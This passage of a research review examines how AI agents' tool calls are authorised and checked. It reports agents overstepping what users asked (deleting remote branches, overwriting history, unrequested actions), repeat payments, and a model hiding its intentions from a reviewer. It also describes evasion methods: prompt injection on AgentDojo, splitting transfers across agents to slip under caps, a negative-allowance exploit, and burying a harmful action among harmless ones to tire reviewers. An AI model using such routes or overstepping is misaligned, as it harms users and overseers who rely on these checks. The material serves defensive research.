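A signature proves who made a statement, but the statement can still be false. In the prescribing example, the interaction service also reports whether the drug is a controlled substance. If it wrongly answers "no", the policy skips the condition about schedules, a safeguard that relies on another source, and the hub may permit the oxycodone. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) describe a similar case in *Agenra*, a policy language for agents. The rules let an agent send a report only to the address in a designated directory. If an attacker changes the directory, the software follows its rules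 and sends the report to the attacker.

Someone could forge a source's attestations by stealing its private key or by breaking the mathematics behind the signatures. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and said that the newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. The Open Agent Passport, *AGENTCAP* and Salfeld-Nebgen's examples all use an older signature method, Ed25519, which is not one of those standards. The companies named no algorithm, so it is unclear whether Ed25519 is among the weakened methods. Designers could replace it without changing how the permits work, but they would also have to protect old log entries, because a forger could otherwise rewrite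 them.

Facts can also change after the check. Suppose the licence service signs its answer at 12:00 with an expiry time of 12:05, and the DEA revokes the licence at 12:02. A request at 12:04 would still pass every check. A shorter expiry time narrows this gap, and checking the licence again just before execution narrows it further, but Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that neither closes it.

Agents that check things for themselves have the same problem, because what they checked can change before they act. Lilienthal and Hong (2025) carried out the first study of this flaw in AI agents, *Mind the Gap*, using 66 realistic tasks. They rewrote prompts, monitored the data for changes and merged the check and the action into a single tool, but all three measures together reduced the share of runs with the flaw only from 12% to 8%. A review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI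 Coding Agents* (2026), cites later work that found the flaw in ten open-source browser agents, where a page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

A permit also reveals little about why the agent requested the action. Fatmi leaves intentions out because judging them would make decisions unpredictable. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) offers a partial remedy, in which software records the user's task in a certificate and compares each tool call, including its likely effect, with that task. If the user asked for a summary of unpaid invoices and the agent tries to pay one, the software blocks the payment. This can stop an agent that follows instructions hidden in a document. It doesn't help if the user's task is fraudulent, or if the software misinterpreted the task when it wrote the certificate.

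Another gap is that Salfeld-Nebgen's hub controls only the actions an organisation has designated, and choosing them takes judgement. A hospital might control "prescribe medication" but not "edit medication list", even though a nurse may give whatever the list contains. General-purpose tools make the problem worse, because an agent that cannot call "delete database" may achieve the same result by running a command in the computer's operating system. *Before the Tool Call* cites advice from the chipmaker NVIDIA that an application can no longer monitor what happens once it passes control to another program. Uchibeke therefore recommends also running agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage they can do.

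Even a complete list can contain wrong rules, and a revision that looks harmless can introduce them. Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of an agent that may delete file A once and file B once. The software searches the agent's permissions in order and uses the first that fits. The first permission covers one deletion of B, and the second covers one deletion of A. A manager then broadens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent now deletes A, it uses up the first permission. It can then delete A again under the second, which should be forbidden, but it can no longer delete B, which should be allowed. To catch such errors, Agenra compares the old and new rules mathematically before the new ones take effect.

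All of these systems also depend on the platform that runs them. The Open Agent Passport prevents bypass only if the agent's software pauses before every tool call, and an attacker who controls that software can skip the pause. An operator can also set the system to allow calls when the authorisation service is down, although the log records that choice. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design that makes decisions on a different machine and keeps passwords off the agent's machine, but it acknowledges that an attacker with full control of the agent's software can still bypass the check. Taking away the agent's keys gives stronger protection, because an attacker who controls the agent then finds nothing there that can carry out the action. However, this makes the hub the more valuable target, since it can execute every governed action.

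### One approval, two payments

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that making each permit valid only once does not guarantee that an approved action happens only once. Suppose a user approves a $500 transfer, the issuer creates a single-use permit, and the bank makes the payment. The bank's confirmation then gets lost, so the agent assumes that the transfer failed and requests it again. If the issuer records only which permits have been used, it will create a new permit, and the bank will make a second payment that the user did not approve.

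Agents often propose an action again when they don't know whether the first attempt worked. Xu and colleagues gave agents 282 high-risk actions and left the result of each one uncertain. In 39.8% of 10,152 runs, the agent proposed an equivalent action again. The rate was 58% when the confirmation was missing.

The proposed remedy is a lasting record that links the user's confirmation to the exact action and the number of times it may happen. A repeated request then leads back to the same record instead of creating a new permission. The bank must also recognise a repeated payment by its reference number and return the earlier result. Without the bank's cooperation, the issuer can limit how many transfers it authorises but cannot be sure how many the bank carries out. The software must also recognise when two differently worded requests mean the same thing, which is the problem that Faramesh's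 standard form addresses.

### Splitting an action to stay under the limit

Under the Open Agent Passport's sample limits of $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a day, an agent could split a larger payment into small ones and send up to $25,000 in a day.

Suppose an agent makes transfers of $4,900, each under the $5,000 limit. Version 1.0 of the passport checks every call separately and keeps no running total, so it can't detect when the agent has passed the daily cap. Sixty such transfers would move $294,000 without any one of them breaking the limit. A draft of version 1.1 adds a running total for each agent. Five transfers then pass, bringing the day's spending to $24,500. The software refuses the sixth because it would bring the total to $29,400, which is over the daily cap.

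The draft calculates the daily total over a sliding window, which can count everything in the previous 24 hours. If the total instead reset to zero at midnight, an agent could make five transfers just before midnight and five just after, moving $49,000 within minutes.

However, the total covers only one agent. Twelve agents with separate passports can each make five transfers of $4,900, which again adds up to $294,000. No agent exceeds its own cap, and every log entry shows a valid decision. One person or one piece of software could direct all twelve. The sample passport's level of verification requires only a GitHub account, which is easy to create. To prevent this, the cap would have to apply to something harder to multiply, such as the bank account that the money leaves.

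Heng (2026) proves in *Global Coherence* that agents cannot protect a shared budget if each one checks only its own spending. One solution is for all the agents to use the same ledger. With a $25,000 cap, the first five $4,900 transfers would pass and the sixth would fail, no matter which agent requested it. Another solution is to give each agent a fixed quota, as long as the quotas add up to no more than the cap. Agents with quotas don't have to consult a central ledger before every payment, but quotas are wasteful. If twelve agents split the $25,000 equally, each would get about $2,083, which is too little for even one $4,900 transfer.

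Telling the agents about the shared limit is not enough. Heng gave teams of three agents a task with a limit of 20 commands per team. The teams exceeded the limit in all five runs, using about three times as many commands as allowed. With a live count, they still exceeded the limit in four runs out of five. When the software kept the count and refused the 21st command, no team exceeded the limit. Five runs are too few to estimate how often agents would exceed a shared limit elsewhere, but the result agrees with the proof.

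Faramesh can keep a shared total because its state covers all the agents of one organisation. In Fatmi's implementation notes, the accounting comes after the decision to permit, so the software could permit two simultaneous requests before it counted either one. If the agents have spent $19,600 and two requests for $4,900 arrive together, each on its own would bring the total to $24,500, but permitting both would bring it to $29,400. Shivakumar and colleagues avoid this by handling one call at a time and deducting from the allowance before the tool runs, but a failed transfer then still uses up part of the allowance.

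Faramesh also keeps each organisation's state strictly separate to protect privacy and security. If the twelve agents belonged to twelve organisations, the pattern would not show up in Faramesh's totals. Only an institution that sees all the payments, such as the receiving bank, could notice the pattern.

An agent may also create helpers, each with its own allowance. *AGENTCAP* requires that a helper's allowance be no larger than its parent's. That rule alone would let an agent with an allowance of five calls create ten helpers with five each, so the gateway would also need to count the calls of the whole group. In *Concordat* (2026), a programming framework for agents, the helper's allowance is subtracted from the parent's, and the same amount cannot be spent twice. An early version mistakenly accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by giving a helper a negative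 one. The next version fixed this.

Running totals work for money and numbers of calls, which the software can add up, but not for steps of different kinds. An agent might read a customer list, convert it to another format and email the file to an outside address. Each step could be legitimate, and there is no total to compare with a cap. *AGENTCAP*'s lists of forbidden combinations can stop such a sequence if somebody thought of it in advance. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) treats how to stop agents splitting a forbidden combination into many small requests as an open research problem. It proposes using software to try every possible sequence of requests up to a certain length, which would either confirm that the rules hold up to that length or find the shortest sequence that defeats them.

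## What tests of software gates have found

A gate with fixed rules works only if the agent cannot go around it, and Fatmi tested this for Faramesh on a single computer. The tool refused all 10,000 attempts to call it directly without the signed artifact that serves as a permit. This is hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper, that the gate controlled 99.93% of execution attempts in normal operation, which would leave about 7 unauthorised executions in every 10,000 attempts. Fatmi attributes the difference to faults and malformed requests that the test program produced on purpose.

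The rules can also be too loose to stop an attack or so strict that they block useful work. Studies usually count successful attacks, but some don't count the useful work blocked.

### A public contest against a banking agent

The company behind the Open Agent Passport runs a public contest called Vault, in which people try to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. A language model handles the conversation, and the passport software decides whether to allow each transfer the model requests. *Before the Tool Call* reports that the software made 4,437 decisions across 1,151 sessions up to March 2026 and refused 54.5% of the requests.

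The contest has five levels. Participants succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) on the easiest level, where the policy allowed payments to anyone and set high limits. All 879 attempts on the hardest level failed, and nobody won the $5,000 prize.

At the easiest level, the gate stopped almost nothing, so the attempts mostly tested the model. The model alone resisted 202 attempts, about a quarter of the total, by never requesting a transfer. The other 586 reached the gate, which allowed 581 of them. The remaining seven wins date from a trial period before the company had fully connected the gate.

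The result from the hardest level provides little evidence about gates that must also let useful work through. Uchibeke describes its policy as "zero capabilities, $0 limit". An agent with that passport could not pay anyone, so the gate would refuse the customer's rent payment as well as a thief's transfer. Elsewhere the paper describes the same policy as permitting transfers to listed recipients within set limits, which would make the result more impressive. The refusals fit the stricter description better. Across the whole contest, the most common reason for refusal (1,453 of 2,419 cases) was that the passport did not list that type of action.

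The two levels are also not a controlled comparison, because participants chose which level to attempt and the hardest one attracted more persistent people. Participants could not see the policy and relied mainly on persuasion rather than technical attacks. Uchibeke acknowledges these limits and discloses having founded the company that develops and operates the software. The paper reports no legitimate transfers, so it gives no estimate of how much useful work either policy would have blocked.

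### Gates that enforce a company's own rules

An agent can break rules without any attacker, for example by giving a customer a refund that the company's policy forbids. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate called PCAS for such cases. PCAS records which messages and tool results led to each action, and checks this history against rules written in a logic language. According to the paper's summary, it raised compliance from 48% to 93%.

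That figure comes from six customer-service tasks, which the researchers chose because they tempt agents to break a rule. In one, a customer wants to cancel a flight for a reason the airline does not accept. Three models attempted each task five times with the gate and five times without it, for 90 runs in each condition. The percentages are in fact the shares of runs that passed, 43 of 90 without the gate and 84 of 90 with it. None of the six failed runs with the gate broke a rule, and neither did the runs that passed. The failures came from other errors, such as choosing the wrong payment method.

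A later version of the paper, which renames the system FORGE, covers all 164 airline and retail tasks in the same benchmark and reports a much smaller improvement. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks.

The airline gain came from tasks in which the gate refused at least one action. The success rate on those tasks rose from 38.6% to 69.7%, while it stayed at 84.8% on the others. FORGE gives the agent a reason for each refusal, and the agent can then try something else. Of the 68 airline runs with a refusal, 52 still succeeded.

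Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, found a similar pattern with a gate that automatically converts a written policy into rules. With the gate, the share of the airline agent's record-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. On retail tasks, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. Task success stayed the same or improved.

In these tests, an agent that breaks the company's rules has usually failed the task as well, so security and usefulness largely coincide. But the benchmark mostly checks the final state of the company's database, so it can miss some violations. Palumbo and colleagues found 17 retail runs without a gate in which the agent broke policy by looking up products before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of those runs still received full marks.

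### Attacks stopped and tasks completed on AgentDojo

The trade-off is sharper when an attacker tries to misuse the agent. Researchers often measure it with AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates office work, team chat, banking and travel booking. The agent receives an ordinary task, but some of the data it reads contains instructions from an attacker, a technique called prompt injection. The benchmark records how often the attacker succeeds and how many ordinary tasks the agent completes.

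In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested a gate whose rules depend on the task. A language model reads the user's request and lists the tools the agent may use and the parameters it may give them. Ordinary software enforces this list. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. The software automatically applies changes that only narrow the permissions, but changes that widen them need approval.

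With GPT-4o as the model, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the main test automatically approved every proposal to widen the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules, the rate fell to 0%. Only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval. The share of tasks completed fell slightly, from 79.4% to 76.3%, according to figures quoted by Yu and colleagues. Shi and colleagues left out two attacks that try to steer the agent towards a different hotel, because they considered these outside the gate's purpose.

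CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, restructures the agent itself. It locks in a plan based on the user's request, so instructions in outside data cannot change the plan. Yu and colleagues report that CaMeL reduced successful attacks to zero for some models. In its best-known configuration, the agent completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% without CaMeL. Across six configurations, the drop in task completion ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points.

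Later tests found that Progent and similar gates reduced task completion more than earlier tests had shown. Yu and colleagues ran Progent and their own gate, NOMOS, on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the same small open model. Progent reduced successful attacks from 46.5% to 5.6%, and NOMOS reduced them to zero. The share of tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 62.5% with Progent and to 70.8% with NOMOS. There were only 16 different tasks, so the difference in task completion between the two gates could be due to chance.

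Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on the whole benchmark with GPT-4o, reminding the agent of the user's task after each set of tool results. The gate reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but completed tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. They also tested a stricter policy that blocks consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted data. Successful attacks fell only slightly further, to 0.6%, while completed tasks fell to 33.2%.

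The table expresses the drop in attack-free tests as a share of the tasks that the agent completed without the gate.

| Gate | Source of the figures | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Completed work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Shi and colleagues; task figures from Yu and colleagues | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% | 4% |
| CaMeL | Yu and colleagues | Zero for some models | 84% → 77% | 8% |
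| NOMOS, banking only | Yu and colleagues | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% | 11% |
| Progent, banking only | Yu and colleagues | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% | 21% |
| FORGE | Palumbo and colleagues | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% | 25% |
| FORGE with the stricter policy | Palumbo and colleagues | 14.1% → 0.6% | 83.7% → 33.2% | 60% |

The table cannot be used to rank the gates, because the tests used different models and tasks. The last column only approximates the share of legitimate work that each gate blocked, because an agent may recover from a refusal or fail for an unrelated reason. FORGE's results come closest to a direct count of blocked work. FORGE refused at least one action in 151 of 485 attack-free runs (31%), and the agent still completed the task in 36 of those 151.

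In the earlier example with $1 million at stake, the gate broke even when it wrongly refused 15% of good actions. A gate that stopped a quarter of the work from getting done would cost more than the harm it prevented, unless a person could finish the refused tasks cheaply.

The benchmark also overstates how many attacks got past FORGE. Palumbo and colleagues examined the 43 attacks that the benchmark counted as successes in 4,745 attacked runs. In 33 of them, FORGE had blocked every harmful call, but the benchmark counted the attempt. In the other ten, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its written answer rather than through a tool call, so no gate on tool calls could have stopped it.

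### Why secure rules block legitimate work

A gate sometimes cannot distinguish a legitimate request from an attack. In one AgentDojo task, a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The request does not give the recipient's account number, so the rules Progent derives from it cannot restrict the recipient, and a payment to the attacker may pass. NOMOS allows payments only to accounts the user has named or paid before. This blocks the payment to the attacker but also the real one, because the biller's account number appears only in the file.

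Looser rules would not solve this problem, because nothing in the request or the payment history distinguishes the biller from the thief. The gate needs other information, such as confirmation from the user or an attestation that the account belongs to the biller. Even under NOMOS's strict rule, the agent made an unwanted payment in 8 of 288 attacked runs. These payments went to people the user had paid before, which the policy permits.

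Other refusals come from badly written rules. Yu and colleagues used a language model to turn written policies into rules, and the model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked the tools needed for authentication. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the draft rules for the airline and 13% of those for the retailer because of such defects. Yu and colleagues also applied draft rules to recordings of an agent that had worked without a gate. One rule, from a set used during development, had no structural defect but would have refused 95.9% of the calls to one tool in runs where the agent completed its task.

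Recordings help catch errors in a gate's rules only if they include cases those errors affect. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate the same airline policy five times and tested each version on three tasks. Success ranged from 67% to 100%, and in nearly all the failures, the gate blocked a cancellation it should have allowed. One cause was a rule that demanded an accepted reason for every cancellation, although the airline requires one only when the customer relies on travel insurance. The recordings used to check the translations contained only three attempted cancellations, all of which broke the policy, so even a rule that blocked every cancellation would have passed.

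### Newer models and harder tests

AgentDojo's standard attacks have become less informative as models have improved. *aiAuthZ* reports a small test in July 2026 with two current models and 20 combinations of task and attack per condition. Neither model let an attack succeed even without a gate, so the gate could not lower the success rate, although it blocked seven calls that would have served the attacker. The gate's strict list of approved recipients also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient. The test contained so few different tasks that this one blocked payment reduced completed work from 100% to 80%.

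Newer models may still need gates despite these results, because real attackers can change their methods when one fails. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) examines this with a system that prevents the model from producing forbidden actions. It reports that ideal rules, fixed in advance, kept successful attacks at zero even as attackers made more attempts. When a language model chose the rules, attackers succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios, but in none of the other three areas. Enforcement was equally strict in both cases, so the weakness was in the choice of rules.

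A better test measures the gate's effect separately from the model's own resistance to attack. *Sapien* (2026) assumes that an attacker already controls the agent and examines whether the rules permit any sequence of tool calls that reaches the attacker's goal. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserts the attacker's tool call into the run after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result does not depend on whether the model would have resisted. A gate that refuses everything would pass such tests, so they need a separate measure of completed work.

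### Delay

The checks take little time. In 1,000 requests to the Open Agent Passport's online service, the median decision took 53 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), and 99% took less than 77. These figures exclude network travel time. Looking up the passport took about 20 milliseconds, applying the policy 15 and signing the decision 10. Running the check locally avoided the network but took a median of 174 milliseconds, because the software had to start a separate program each time. A tool call itself typically takes between 200 milliseconds and several seconds, according to *Before the Tool Call*.

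Other gates are faster, although their measurements cover different steps. Faramesh took a median of 2.24 milliseconds on one computer, and FORGE's median was below one millisecond in the customer-service tests. But when Yu and colleagues rebuilt a gate that has a language model read the conversation before each change, the average run took 74% longer.

When a gate uses fixed rules, recovering from a refusal can take the agent longer than the gate's check. FORGE lengthened the average AgentDojo run from 5.9 to 7.7 seconds, partly because the agent had to reason again and try another action after a refusal. None of these figures includes time spent waiting for a person to approve a request.

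## How well people and models judge requests for approval

A fixed rule can check whether a payment is within a limit, but some requests need judgement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (outdated lines of work on a piece of software). The agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the local ones. A gate can refer such requests to a person or a second AI model. Most of the evidence on how well either judges them comes from coding agents, which ask for permission many times a day.

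### How often people approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate is compatible with careful review. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them. But users seem to look harder when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, and they reject 39% of these plans. They probably reject some of them because they prefer a different approach, not because they are concerned about safety.

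Many users turn off approval requests. Anthropic's February 2026 study of real use, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to The Greek Courier's 2026 repost of the study. Some users therefore seem to watch the agent work instead of approving its actions in advance.

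By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a request for approval. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python to run, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Agents can damage files when users switch off approval checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

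In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans. In this mode, a model reviews actions instead of the user. Auto mode has since become the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### Habituation and automation bias

People pay less attention to a prompt the more often they see it. This problem, called habituation, is older than AI agents. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied the screens that listed an Android app's permissions before installation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study as finding that few users paid attention to these screens or understood them. A phone user saw one such screen per app, whereas an agent can produce hundreds of requests in a session.

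In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software professionals how they handle agents' requests for approval. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so people may be less careful than the figures suggest.

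Anthropic tested how well people judge permission requests in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Each tester worked on a coding task in a test environment, and partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw the command early in the session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

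The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test measured. They also had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the agent and reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes.

People did much better in two other experiments. In Hossain and colleagues' study, participants refused between 45% and 76% of unsafe requests, depending on what the request showed. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants who decided on every action refused about 60% of the actions that went beyond the task. However, half of the requests in the first study and 7 of 18 in the second deserved refusal, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous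 command among many routine ones, which is closer to ordinary work. The studies also used different people and different kinds of unsafe action, so the rarity of bad requests may explain only part of the gap.

Automation bias is a separate problem, in which people accept output without checking it because a machine produced it. Reviewers are exposed to it when the agent describes its own request or when software adds a recommendation. Hossain and colleagues cite an experiment in which a better display of agents' work helped people find errors faster but also raised their false confidence.

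### What the reviewer can see

A request can look harmless because the evidence against it is in earlier instructions and actions. In Hossain and colleagues' example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. The agent copies the individual invoices into a file called "report.csv" and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, so nothing in the request shows the problem.

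The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four versions of the approval screen. Each volunteer judged six unsafe and six legitimate requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
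| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The better arrangement in the last version may have helped further, but with only 20 people per version, the difference could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Some commands can't be judged even from their full text. The command "make clean" might delete temporary files in one project and the original source code in another, because its effect depends on a file in the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a gate called Caper that first runs each command in an isolated environment. A second model then receives a short report of what changed and decides whether to keep the result or restore the earlier state.

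Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly damaged files, and on 102 harmless versions with identical commands. Without Caper's report, the reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With the report, those figures fell to 1.0% and 7.8%. The median decision took 3.2 seconds. But the method works only for effects that software can undo. Caper cuts off network access during the trial run because it could not take back an email or a payment.

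### Models as reviewers

In auto mode, Claude Code reads files and edits those inside the project without review. Most other actions, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), go to a reviewing model. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to approve something harmful. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision. If it flags the action, it analyses the same evidence again at greater length.

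OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. It reviews actions that would leave the agent's sandbox. It approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests at OpenAI, a higher share than Claude Code's users approve.

Error rates depend heavily on the test.

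| Reviewer and source | Test | Cases | Harmful actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode (Anthropic) | Employees' ordinary tool calls | 10,000 | – | 0.4% |
| Auto mode (Anthropic) | Real actions that exceeded the user's instructions | 52 | 17% | – |
| Auto mode (Anthropic) | Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% | – |
| Auto mode (Anthropic) | Clearly dangerous commands from the experiment with testers | 1,053 | 11% | – |
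| Auto-review (Trębacz and colleagues) | Artificial cases of an agent exceeding instructions | – | 9.7% | – |
| Auto-review (Trębacz and colleagues) | Artificial prompt injections | – | 0.7% | – |

The 17% miss rate comes from about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (PR means a proposed code change) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

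Auto mode is far more likely to let harmful actions through when instructions are ambiguous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 128 tasks that deliberately left the target or the level of risk unclear, and it let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far. One reason is that more than a third of all the actions were file edits inside the project, which auto mode does not review. Even among the 160 actions that the model did review, it let through 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

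Anthropic has since given the model more context, such as whether a destination is public or private. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the system before and after the changes, and the share of attacks the system missed fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were artificial, so neither figure estimates the error rate in ordinary use.

In a test commissioned by Anthropic, outside researchers made 720 prompt-injection attempts, and none succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the gate works, because only 0.09% succeeded on average when the same models ran without it. The results for Codex are more informative. Auto-review reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 19.03% to 5.83%, so it stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

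Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for inspection. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

In a commentary on *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that automatic review is better than constant requests for approval, but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version could stop an agent from following a project's instructions to install a package that secretly steals data. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make harmless-looking requests or act inside the sandbox, where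 nobody reviews it.

### How many reviewers a company would need

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each of which makes 20 governed requests a day, and a person needs three minutes to judge each one:

1,000 × 20 × 3 minutes = 60,000 minutes = 1,000 hours

Reviewing every request would take 1,000 hours a day, which is full-time work for 125 reviewers working eight-hour days without breaks. If only 1% of the requests reach a person, the work falls to 10 hours a day, or slightly more than one full-time reviewer can do.

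A rate of 1% is realistic for coding agents. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed review. Auto-review approved 713 of these and refused seven. The agent then found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. At that rate of three in 720, about 83 of the company's 20,000 daily requests would go to a person, which is roughly four hours of work.

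Most of the few requests that reach a person may still be harmless. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and a model misses 17% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, as in Anthropic's tests. Out of a million actions, it would stop 83 of the 100 harmful ones and about 4,000 harmless ones. If a person reviewed everything it stopped, only about 1 in 49 of those actions would be harmful, so the reviewer could become habituated again.

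A company could also cut the cost by letting reviewers hurry. Participants who judged every action in Yan's experiment took about eight seconds per decision. At that speed, fewer than six people could handle all 20,000 requests, and the records would still show a human approval for each action that went ahead.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show how sending more requests to a person can make a system less safe. The simulated reviewer judges the first C requests perfectly. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%:

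r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests reviewed so far. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is 60% reliable at the 45th request and 20% reliable from the 65th onwards. When the reviewer saw every action in a set of 125 difficult ones, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. With the best setting, which sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer, 42% of the dangerous actions got through.

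An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, an attack hidden among 50 harmless actions had a 40% chance of success when the policy sent most routine actions to the reviewer. These results depend on an assumed rate of fatigue, which Turan did not measure in people. Anthropic's experiment supports the direction of the effect, but even its fresh reviewers were far from perfect.

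### Ways to reduce the load

Risk tiers let low-risk actions through and reserve review for the rest. OpenAI's sandbox and auto mode's exemption for project files both work this way. *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that an automatic system at Meta reviewed more than 535,000 code changes and put more than 331,000 into use. These changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of changes that people had reviewed. The comparison suggests that the sorting worked, but it does not show that the system reviews better than people do, because the system probably received safer changes to begin with.

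Tiers fail when a dangerous action is placed in a low tier, as with the unreviewed file edits in Ji and colleagues' test. People may also disagree about where an action belongs. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions as three different reviewers. When playing the pragmatic reviewer, it labelled 87 of them safe, but only 45 when playing the cautious one.

Batch permits settle many decisions at once through standing rules, such as "never delete anything". Yan tested them with 113 people who do not work in software. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group decided on every action, a second decided only on the actions a model passed to them, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

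The group with standing rules blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% for the group that decided every time and 53.9% for the group with the model. This was mainly because participants chose "ask me" for 81% of their rules, which postponed the decision. When asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. The rules reduced approval requests from 18 to about 11 but did not reliably save time. Participants in all three groups felt similarly in control.

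Yan's definition of an unrequested action includes some that people may have welcomed, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most participants in every group approved. But participants also set weak rules where strict ones would not have hindered the assigned tasks. Only 10 of 35 chose "never" for access to private information, although no task needed it.

In the group that had the model, it referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who then approved 46% of them. Model reviewers have more test evidence than any other remedy, but when they send doubtful cases to a person, a correct warning helps only if that person acts on it.

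Two-person rules require two reviewers to agree, as EU law does for some biometric identifications. None of these experiments tested two human reviewers. If each reviewer independently caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, together they would catch about 25%, and the company would need 250 reviewers instead of 125.

In practice, reviewers tend to miss the same things. In Anthropic's figures, auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The human testers would have caught about 16 of these if their errors had been independent of the model's, but they caught only six. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% with auto mode alone to 89.6%.

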